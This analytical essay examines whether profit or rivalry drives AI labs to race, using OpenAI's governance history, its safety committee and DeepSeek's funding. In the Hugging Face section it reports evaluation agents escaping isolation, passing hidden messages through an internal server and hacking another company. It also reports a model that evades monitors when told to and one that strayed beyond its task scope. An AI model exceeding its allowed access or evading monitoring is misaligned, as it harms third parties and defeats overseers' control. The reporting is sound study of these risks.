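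There were other safeguards. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and members with a stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman told Musk that the investors all understood that they should never expect a profit. OpenAI later said that the cap was partly meant to remove the temptation to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". (In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this structure with a public benefit corporation whose shares have no such cap.)

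An early draft of the announcement, which Altman sent to Musk, gave a more competitive reason for the change. In the draft, OpenAI had "needed" to grow faster because investment in computing was growing exponentially in the field. In the published version, it had "decided" to grow faster after learning from experience that the most impressive systems used the most computing. Both reasons may be true, but the draft's reason fits the emails better.

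OpenAI therefore took on investors partly because it was racing, as the multipolar-trap account predicts of a charity that tries to keep up with a much richer rival. Those investors could then add pressure of their own. By October 2019 Microsoft had invested $1 billion, and Altman was saying that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019).

### Promises to hold back

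Brockman did not think that winning was worth any risk. He wrote to Musk in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". (The same email proposed a massive data centre and growth to 900 staff by the end of 2020.)

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

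Ordinary companies don't make promises like this. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it would make the race much safer, because it amounts to having no enmity towards a careful rival. But OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals qualified, and its founders had recently described the head of the leading laboratory as a possible dictator. The Charter also said that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge" of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough. This committed OpenAI to keeping up with everyone else until a suitable rival came close to AGI.

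Nothing tested the promise while OpenAI was a charity, because no laboratory was near AGI. OpenAI repeated the promise when it took on investors in 2019, and said it would merge with another organisation even if the investors received nothing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, noted that a new statement of principles in April 2026 did not mention the promise, although the Charter stayed on OpenAI's website. In the new statement, OpenAI says only that it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects at times to solve serious safety problems before going further.

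OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, is better evidence of restraint because it involved an actual decision. In February 2019, a month before announcing its capped-profit company, OpenAI presented the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It first released a version with 124 million parameters, then larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse.

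Some other developers copied this caution. OpenAI reported in August that the company Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had also held back their larger models. In a multipolar trap, we would expect them to take advantage of OpenAI's delay instead. Even so, more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2, and OpenAI considered the likelihood of replication, among other factors, when deciding what to release.

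The GPT-2 case shows that OpenAI could delay a release without waiting for others to agree. It is weaker evidence about racing to build AGI, because OpenAI delayed publication and not research. Keeping a model private does not help competitors, so the delay did little to weaken OpenAI's position against Google. Most of the staged release also took place after OpenAI had taken on investors, so the case can't show whether a charity behaves differently from a company. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the original fear "a misplaced worry" but said OpenAI learned from it to release its systems in stages.

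The evidence that the charity raced concerns its pay, its computing plans and its leaders' reasons for hurrying. The emails contain no example of it skipping a safety test to beat a rival.

### Did the founders want wealth or control all along?

Musk's lawsuit ended without a ruling on the founders' conduct. On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine found after two hours that he had sued too late, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the case.

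Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the jury did not rule on the merits. It left open whether the founders' dealings with Musk had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

A defender of the anti-capitalist account could therefore still argue that OpenAI's founders raced because they expected it to become a company and make them rich. Brockman's notes give this argument some support. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics", as Fortune reported. That year he and Sutskever admitted to Musk that hopes of a financial return within a few years had affected how they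 negotiated. In his deposition, Brockman said that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive but "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). By May 2026 his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion.

Brockman's notes and the admission to Musk date from the months when the founders were negotiating over shares, well after the first pay rises and Musk's alarm about DeepMind. Brockman gave his deposition years later, for Musk's lawsuit. Altman promised start-up pay in his first email, but a month later he suggested giving researchers shares in Y Combinator's companies, so that their gains would not depend on what they built, and OpenAI later offered the founding team such shares. The prospect of wealth probably made a for-profit company more attractive to Brockman in 2017, but it doesn't explain as well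 why OpenAI was already so anxious about DeepMind in early 2016.

The desire for control goes back further, to June 2015, when Altman proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use the technology when the right use was not obvious. Musk later sought control for himself, and Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him. Altman testified in 2026 that the founders thought no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

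That supports the view that profit is one of several reasons to race. A founder of a charity could want control for its own sake, or want to keep it from someone he trusted less. It is hard to tell from the emails which motive a founder had, because either would make him want to build AGI first.

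## Did OpenAI's nonprofit board ever slow it down?

When OpenAI set up a company to take on investors in 2019, its nonprofit kept control of that company. The nonprofit's directors had no duty to make money for anyone and could dismiss the chief executive, so on paper they were well placed to slow the company down. If profit makes developers race, we would expect such a board to slow the company, though it could do so only if it knew what the company was planning.

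### What the directors did not know

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success set off a commercial boom in AI. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University who had joined the board in 2021, later said the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She also claimed that Sam Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

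Toner's account is weak evidence that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out, because the directors might have approved the launch if Altman had asked them. But if her account is accurate, the board had no chance to delay OpenAI's most important product.

According to testimony, people in India used a version of GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing search engine before OpenAI's internal safety review. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, his lawyer Steven Molo made a separate, disputed claim that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one.

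According to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra, Molo presented the GPT-4 Turbo claim as an assumption in a question to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was not testifying that the conduct had happened, and the jury never ruled on whether it had.

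### Was the dismissal about pace or candour?

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. In their own accounts, the directors mostly describe a breakdown of trust rather than a charity's attempt to stop a reckless company. Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened them. She told an interviewer that all four directors who voted for the dismissal had concluded they could not believe what Altman told them.

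She said the conflict escalated after she co-published a paper that October which presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. By her account, Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, which was already discussing whether to fire him.

Natasha McCauley, another of the four, gave a similar account in a video deposition that the jury watched. She listed "buckets of concerns", among them Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies and complaints from senior staff. She also testified that doubts were growing about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the company, just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. The board dismissed Altman over his lack of candour, which mattered partly because a board that cannot trust its chief executive's reports has no good way to judge whether a launch should wait.

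Altman was back within five days. Staff had threatened to leave en masse, and the threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to take on Altman and those who followed him. Many employees also stood to lose money, since the company's collapse would have ruined a pending sale of their shares. Altman returned with a new board, which kept only one of the four directors who had fired him, Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora.

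The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep the organisation together without him. Supporters of the anti-capitalist account can point out that employees held shares and that the company offering them jobs was OpenAI's biggest investor. But a charity with no shares would also be in trouble if a rich rival offered jobs to its whole staff. OpenAI had feared in 2015 that DeepMind would do this. We can't tell how many employees would have stayed if they had owned no shares.

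In a 2024 article for The Economist, quoted by Hetzner, Toner and McCauley concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had recently lost a fight with the company, but few people had seen its governance more closely.

Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, supported part of their case at the trial. She testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she worked there. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Under cross-examination she said that massive computing power was necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Sutskever had argued in 2017, when OpenAI was still a charity, that the mission did require it. Her testimony is some evidence that commercial pressure made things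 worse, though stronger rivals may also have played a part.

### A committee that can stop a release

In May 2024 the new board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on critical safety decisions. The committee initially had four members, including Altman (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman left the committee. According to The Decoder, the other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's chief lawyer.

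The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had been reviewing the plan and could have objected to it. In California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta said that his office had won concessions after extensive negotiations. The main terms on safety and control appear in the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025):

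- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore the financial interests of stockholders.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. It has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board only, but may attend every meeting of the company's board.
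- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them. Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors had to serve on its board alone.
- The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.

Delaware obtained terms that closely match California's. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, compares the two sets of terms in a review of OpenAI's compliance.

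The rule on stockholders is unusual because it removes the shareholder profit motive from one kind of decision at a company that otherwise has investors to satisfy. Rivalry can still influence that decision, because a director who believed humanity would be safer if OpenAI reached AGI first could vote for speed while thinking only of the mission, much as the founders did in 2017.

At first, the public didn't know how often the committee used its powers. Soon after the restructuring, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, but he said that the agreements largely confirmed authority it already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

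Kolter gave more detail when he testified in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Lopatto and Field's live coverage of the trial. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he added that the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, and that these requests had also ended up delaying models. He said nobody had pushed back.

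This is the clearest evidence that a nonprofit body has slowed OpenAI down. It is unclear by how much, because the public doesn't know when or why the committee made its two requests. A two-month delay during a rival's launch would be strong evidence of restraint, unlike a two-day wait for missing test results. The lack of pushback is ambiguous too, since managers have little reason to resist a delay that does them no harm. Kolter was a director of an organisation that Musk was suing for abandoning its mission, so he had an interest in showing that its safeguards worked.

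### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two months later, OpenAI's models hacked another company. OpenAI had been measuring their skill at cyberattacks with ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had relaxed their usual safeguards to see what they could do.

Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and then used the same server to get online. Some of those that were stuck broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers.

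OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a timeline, which shows that staff had several chances to stop this:

1. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or understand its importance.
2. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the board. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
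3. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team closed one route that they had used and rebuilt the server, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were online again and had a new message board.
4. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later.

The people who let the tests continue were therefore operational staff. There is no public information on whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI (2026) said in its 21 July notice that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls and their impact. This wording suggests that management chose the controls and kept the committee informed.

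The break-in is good evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence of racing. Resuming the tests within days of a crash looks hasty, and a company under less competitive pressure might have investigated for longer. But OpenAI's explanation was that the right people had not understood what the agents were doing, which could also happen in a slow organisation with poor internal communication.

### Who paused Astra?

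OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During the pause, it tightened the security of its research systems.

A second reason for caution emerged in early August, when tests suggested that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a pause on any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

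Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's largest planned training run was also on hold, though smaller runs continued. The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

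The large run restarted on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level but judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the first version, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The delayed run was part of the work on future versions, so its restart did not determine that date.

OpenAI says only that "we" made these decisions. None of the three August and September announcements mentions the committee or the board, and neither does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release. The simplest reading is that management decided on the pause, the restart and the release. The committee may have approved some of these decisions in private, as its powers would allow, but there is no public evidence that the nonprofit was responsible for the pause.

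If management did make the decision, the pause is evidence against the view that either competition or profit makes restraint impossible. A company with investors and close competitors held back its largest training run without waiting for anyone else to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

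However, the pause lasted weeks and covered only part of the work. OpenAI also had selfish reasons for it. The agents had gained full control of one of its research clusters, and an attack on another company brings legal trouble even to a developer that doesn't care about its mission. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superhuman AI, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause".

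The release can also be criticised because GPT-6 Astra was better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its behaviour than Sol's, and Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI answered that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in the first place, which may be right but doesn't make the model easier to monitor.

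At the end of September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It is unclear whether the committee asked for the delay. As with GPT-2 in 2019, the decision shows that OpenAI can withhold a finished model on its own, and this time it had a great deal of revenue to lose.

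### Part-time overseers

Not For Private Gain doubted that the committee was equipped to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. When the review came out in September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had joined both boards in July, run large businesses that are OpenAI customers.

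The campaign also objected to how OpenAI had handled Astra. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework did not specify safeguards for a model at the critical level, because the company had intended to add them before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the safeguards were added, so OpenAI had to work out its precautions as it went along. It had promised in August to revise the framework.

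OpenAI's witnesses, by contrast, said that safety work was done in the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Kolter said that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, and that other teams had taken over some of the research of the teams OpenAI had closed. On this view, the committee does not need a large staff because it only has to check other people's work. But it then depends on the company to tell it what needs checking, and Toner complained that the old board could not rely on the company to do that.

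On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government on testing advanced models. The Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, but he can question technical claims about safety that someone without a technical background might have to take on trust.

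His appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, met the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, called this the bare minimum because nine of the 11 directors still sat on both boards. It also noted that the California attorney general's office was investigating the Hugging Face incident.

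OpenAI had not published the first annual report on its mission by September 2026, and does not seem to have done so by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had delayed a model and what it knew before the break-in.

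## Does DeepSeek race without needing to make money?

DeepSeek, an AI laboratory in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, took no outside money for its first three years, until June 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from the profits of his hedge fund. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a cheap and capable model that anyone could download. Because Liang had no donors or investors to satisfy, he could set the laboratory's pace himself, which makes DeepSeek a good test of whether a developer hurries when nobody is asking it for a return.

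### One rich backer

Liang's fund, High-Flyer, is a quantitative hedge fund, which trades on the predictions of statistical models. It opened in 2015 and was managing about 100 billion yuan by 2021. It was buying AI chips long before it set up DeepSeek. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer*, an interview with Liang (于, 2023), the fund's first AI supercomputer cost about 200 million yuan and had 1,100 GPUs. Its successor cost 1 billion yuan in 2021 and had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In 2023 no more than five companies in China had that many GPUs.

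Liang bought those 10,000 chips before ChatGPT existed, so the purchase can't have been a response to it. He said that trading alone would have needed only a few chips, and compared the purchase to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play it. He began hiring for DeepSeek at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. A rival's product therefore influenced when DeepSeek started, though Liang may simply have learned from ChatGPT that the method worked.

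Liang looked for outside funders in 2023. The venture capitalists he spoke to wanted products soon and needed to sell their stakes eventually. He concluded that a laboratory that put research first would struggle to raise money from them. He said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for such research, "because it's not profitable". High-Flyer's research budget paid for it instead, and Liang said he could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan that the fund gave to good causes each year.

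DeepSeek had one rich backer, but it was not a charity, so Liang could legally have taken profits out of it or sold it. He also had more freedom than a founder with venture capital, whose investors need a sale or a stock-market listing to get their money back. OpenAI's leaders risked losing Musk's donations when they refused to give him control, whereas Liang needed nobody else's approval to fund DeepSeek. This also meant that no donor or investor could make him slow down.

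DeepSeek's money came from trading in financial markets, so it was not outside capitalism. It was free only from the pressure to earn a return from its models. But on the anti-capitalist account, this pressure is what makes AI developers race.

### Curiosity, AGI and China's place

Liang said in 2023 that curiosity drove DeepSeek's research. He suspected that human thinking is essentially a language process, in which case AGI might grow out of language models, and he wanted to find out whether he was right.

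He gave a more competitive reason in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. For 30 years, he said, Chinese companies had waited for better hardware and software to arrive from the West and then made money from applications. He wanted China to become "a contributor instead of freeriding", and said that Chinese AI could not follow forever. He estimated that China's best developers needed four times as much computing power as the world's best for the same result, because weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement and less efficient use of data doubled it again. DeepSeek was trying to close that gap.

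Unlike curiosity, the wish to stop following depends on having a rival, and it could make a laboratory hurry. Still, more than one country can be a contributor. DeepSeek publishes its methods and lets others download its models, which would make little sense if it were trying to beat them. Liang doesn't talk about a rival's victory in either interview the way OpenAI's founders talked about a DeepMind victory. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with so little enmity has little reason to cut its precautions to win.

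These were public interviews, and both motives would have appealed to the young researchers Liang was trying to hire. ChinaTalk also noticed that DeepSeek's mission statement, which was about unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity, mentioned neither competition nor safety.

### An accidental price war

In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model at about 1 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu AI, another Chinese start-up, cut the price of an entry-level product five days later. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the first to match DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed.

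Liang said he had not meant to start a price war and had "accidentally" become a catfish, a Chinese metaphor for a newcomer that stirs up an industry. He said DeepSeek had worked at its own pace and set its price by adding a small margin to its costs. A new design had cut the model's memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount, so the hedge fund was not subsidizing the low price. Liang had not expected the large companies, whose costs were much higher, to sell at a loss.

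We only have Liang's word for his intentions, but his explanation fits the figures. If he was telling the truth, DeepSeek was not trying to win customers, yet it set off a price war among companies that were. Each of them gave up its margin because a rival had done so, as the multipolar-trap account would predict, and DeepSeek's lack of interest in profit did not reduce the competition.

A price war is not a race in the sense used here, since a cheaper model need not be rushed or less safe. It could still affect safety indirectly. In Tsoy's model, stronger competition can reduce firms' profits and, with them, total spending on safety.

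### What Liang told investors

In the spring of 2026 DeepSeek began looking for outside money, and in May Liang held a long online meeting with investors. Minutes of the meeting spread across the Chinese internet in late July. Bloomberg had not confirmed that they were authentic, and DeepSeek had not commented, according to *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026), China Money Network's summary of a Bloomberg report. But an earlier account supports their general message. In June, before the leak, a source told Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that Liang had said at the meeting that DeepSeek's only interest was in making its models more intelligent.

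In the minutes, Liang rejects maximising profit and does not want to build a consumer "super app". 虎嗅's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) quotes him as saying that the first few dozen employees never thought about getting rich or going public, and would not have come if they had. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he also admitted that DeepSeek had considered shutting down its consumer products in 2025 because it put so little work into them.

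He had some interest in revenue. He suggested that business customers might bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and that DeepSeek could soon make a profit and go public. He argued that a worthy mission leads to a stronger business. A founder would say this to potential investors, but one who was only after money probably wouldn't have told them how little he cared about consumers.

The minutes also contain the clearest sign of rivalry. Liang wanted to cut DeepSeek's lag behind the United States to six months or even three, and was buying all the chips he could get at a reasonable price. A target that depends on a rival's progress gives a developer a reason to speed up whenever the rival does. But this target is modest, because meeting it would still leave DeepSeek behind. Liang's limit on price also suggests he was not desperate to keep up, since a desperate developer would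 pay whatever sellers asked.

Liang cared less about where the chips came from. He said larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He was presumably referring to American export controls, though ChinaTalk did not explain the phrase. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and Liang said he bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry.

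ChinaTalk concluded that Liang "doesn't sound like he is racing against time". He told investors that his researchers rarely work overtime and spend no more than half their hours on compulsory tasks. They can spend the rest on whatever interests them if there is computing power to spare. He argued that good ideas come from idle curiosity, which pressure drives out. ChinaTalk also pointed out that a trailing developer has an interest in believing that the race is far from over.

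Nobody mentioned the dangers of AGI in the four-hour investor meeting. Investor meetings may not be the usual place to discuss them, but Liang talked about AGI at length and raised many other subjects that had little to do with returns. A developer that is in no hurry may still be careless. In the race models, teams know about the danger and accept more of it to win, but a laboratory that gives the danger little thought could take the same risks without any rivals.

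### Outside money without outside votes

In 2024, Liang had no plans to raise money for DeepSeek. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, and he blamed bans on exports of advanced chips for holding the company back. Two years later, he decided to raise money. 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地* attributes the change to the rising cost of computing and fiercer competition for talent, which had made it harder to rely on High-Flyer's profits. A Chinese commentary translated by Sinocism (2026) described the decision as a break with Liang's principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization".

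DeepSeek closed its first funding round in June 2026. Liang put in 20 billion yuan of his own, about two-fifths of the total. The technology company Tencent invested 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. (An English-language page on the news site 36Kr overstates the figures for this round tenfold.) All but one of the outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They gave up voting rights and agreed not to sell their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The exception was the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested 1 billion yuan directly and can vote.

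The October round was twice as large. Most of its details come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarises in Chinese. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) gives an estimate of Liang's remaining stake, and 虎嗅 gives the earlier one. DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms of either round.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
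| Money raised | About 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | About 400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Liang's stake afterwards | 84% | 67% |

The October investors bought 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). State investors put in 27% of the money, so they own a little under 5% of the company. These state investors include the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life. None of the new investors has a vote, 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. They hold their shares through another partnership, whose managing partner is a company 99% owned by Liang.

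Investors accepted these terms because they had little choice. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that some asked for better conditions and were told there was no room to negotiate. One state-owned investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure. The Chinese government can influence a company without votes, but these terms give it little formal power over DeepSeek.

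Liang also showed that he could do without the money for a while. He was reportedly furious about the leak, and *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that DeepSeek told investors in late July that it was suspending the second round. A founder who thought that every month counted would probably not have risked billions of dollars' worth of computing over a leak. But the delay was short, and demand was so strong that he may have felt sure the investors would wait.

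### Did the money change DeepSeek's pace?

DeepSeek (2025) keeps a dated list of its releases, which now runs from July 2024 to November 2026. The company did not rush out a sequel after R1 made it famous. It released an update of R1 in May 2025 but never an R2, and almost 16 months passed between V3, in December 2024, and a preview of V4, in April 2026. The longest gap between releases on the list, nearly five months, came just before that preview.

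The list provides no evidence that DeepSeek brought a launch forward to answer a rival. But the slow pace does not prove that Liang was holding back, because he may have wanted to go faster and lacked the chips. DeepSeek also released the V4 preview in the month it began raising money, so the need to impress investors may have been part of the reason for it.

If investors made DeepSeek race, we would expect releases to speed up after June 2026. The list shows four new or updated models between mid-June and early December 2026, the same number as in that period of 2025. It leaves out the finished version of the smaller V4 model, which came out on 31 July. V4-Pro, the larger version, stayed in preview for more than three months, until August. In late October, V5 was still only a name in DeepSeek's published code, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code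 repository* (2026), and it was not on the list by mid-November.

In September DeepSeek advertised its V4.1-Flash model as beating models from its Chinese rivals Moonshot and Z.AI on several benchmarks, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI on some. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) placed the launch in the context of growing competition among Chinese developers over capability and price. But such benchmark comparisons are ordinary advertising and don't show that DeepSeek hurried.

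Spending and hiring have changed more. DeepSeek already paid well in its early days. A former intern told 中国新闻周刊's *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (2026) that his pay was better than at many competitors. In 2026 it began hiring researchers on a much larger scale. It doubled the target for its second funding round partway through because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and it worried about an AI bubble. The concern about chip prices suggests that it was bidding against other buyers, but fear of a bubble would make any prudent company raise money early.

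DeepSeek's cost of keeping up was rising before it took on investors, so they cannot have caused the rise. OpenAI's charity took on investors in 2019 for a similar reason. Unlike OpenAI's leaders, Liang could put in two-fifths of the first round himself and dictate terms to the other investors.

His investors may still gain influence over time. DeepSeek appointed its first chief financial officer in September. It reportedly plans to file to list on Shanghai's STAR Market by the end of 2026 and to start trading in 2027 (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*). A listing would end the five-year ban on selling, so the June investors have a reason to want one soon, and to want impressive models before it. They invested only six months ago, so it is too early to tell whether they will get their way.

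DeepSeek does not seem to have paused its work for safety reasons, with or without investors. In a policy of 3 December 2026, it promised to withhold any release whose risks it considers unacceptable. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, presented the policy as part of a wider move among AI companies to strengthen safety governance, alongside OpenAI's pause in some of its training and Anthropic's decision to postpone the start of training for its next model from November to January. Those two commercial rivals had already paused or postponed training, while DeepSeek had only promised to withhold releases. But DeepSeek's models are less capable than theirs, so it may have had less reason to stop. Liang has not used the usual excuse that others would not stop, but he has said so little about the dangers that he has had little need to justify carrying on.

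## Did Chinese state money multiply competing models?

DeepSeek started up in 2023, when so many Chinese organisations released large models that state media began to call the competition the "Hundred Model War", according to China Media Project. Many of these organisations could get money from cities and provinces. City officials have no shareholders, but they compete with one another for companies, growth and their superiors' approval. If their money drew in more developers, it created competition without a profit motive behind it.

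### How many models, and whose?

In May 2023 an institute under China's science ministry counted 79 models with more than 1 billion parameters, from teams in 14 provincial regions. Beijing had 38 and Guangdong 20, according to Asia News Network's *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (2023). The research firm CCID Consulting counted about 130 language models by July, 64 of them launched since January, Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) reported. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, cited a figure of 238 by October in a speech covered by ThePrint. In July 2025 China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) put the total at 1,509, out of 3,755 worldwide.

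Totals like these depend on what people count and overstate the number of serious competitors. In January 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) announced that the city had registered more than 200 models with the national regulator, or 30% of the country's total. That implies about 700 registered models nationwide, less than half of the 1,509.

Most of the competing models came from private companies. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025 and found that private firms, from Alibaba to the tutoring company TAL, had led throughout. Among state-owned companies, China Mobile had three models, China Telecom five and the computer maker Inspur seven. Universities and government offices mostly built specialised models, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineers. The registry also includes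 models that developers made by adapting someone else's open model, which costs far less than starting from scratch.

### Why cities back the same industry

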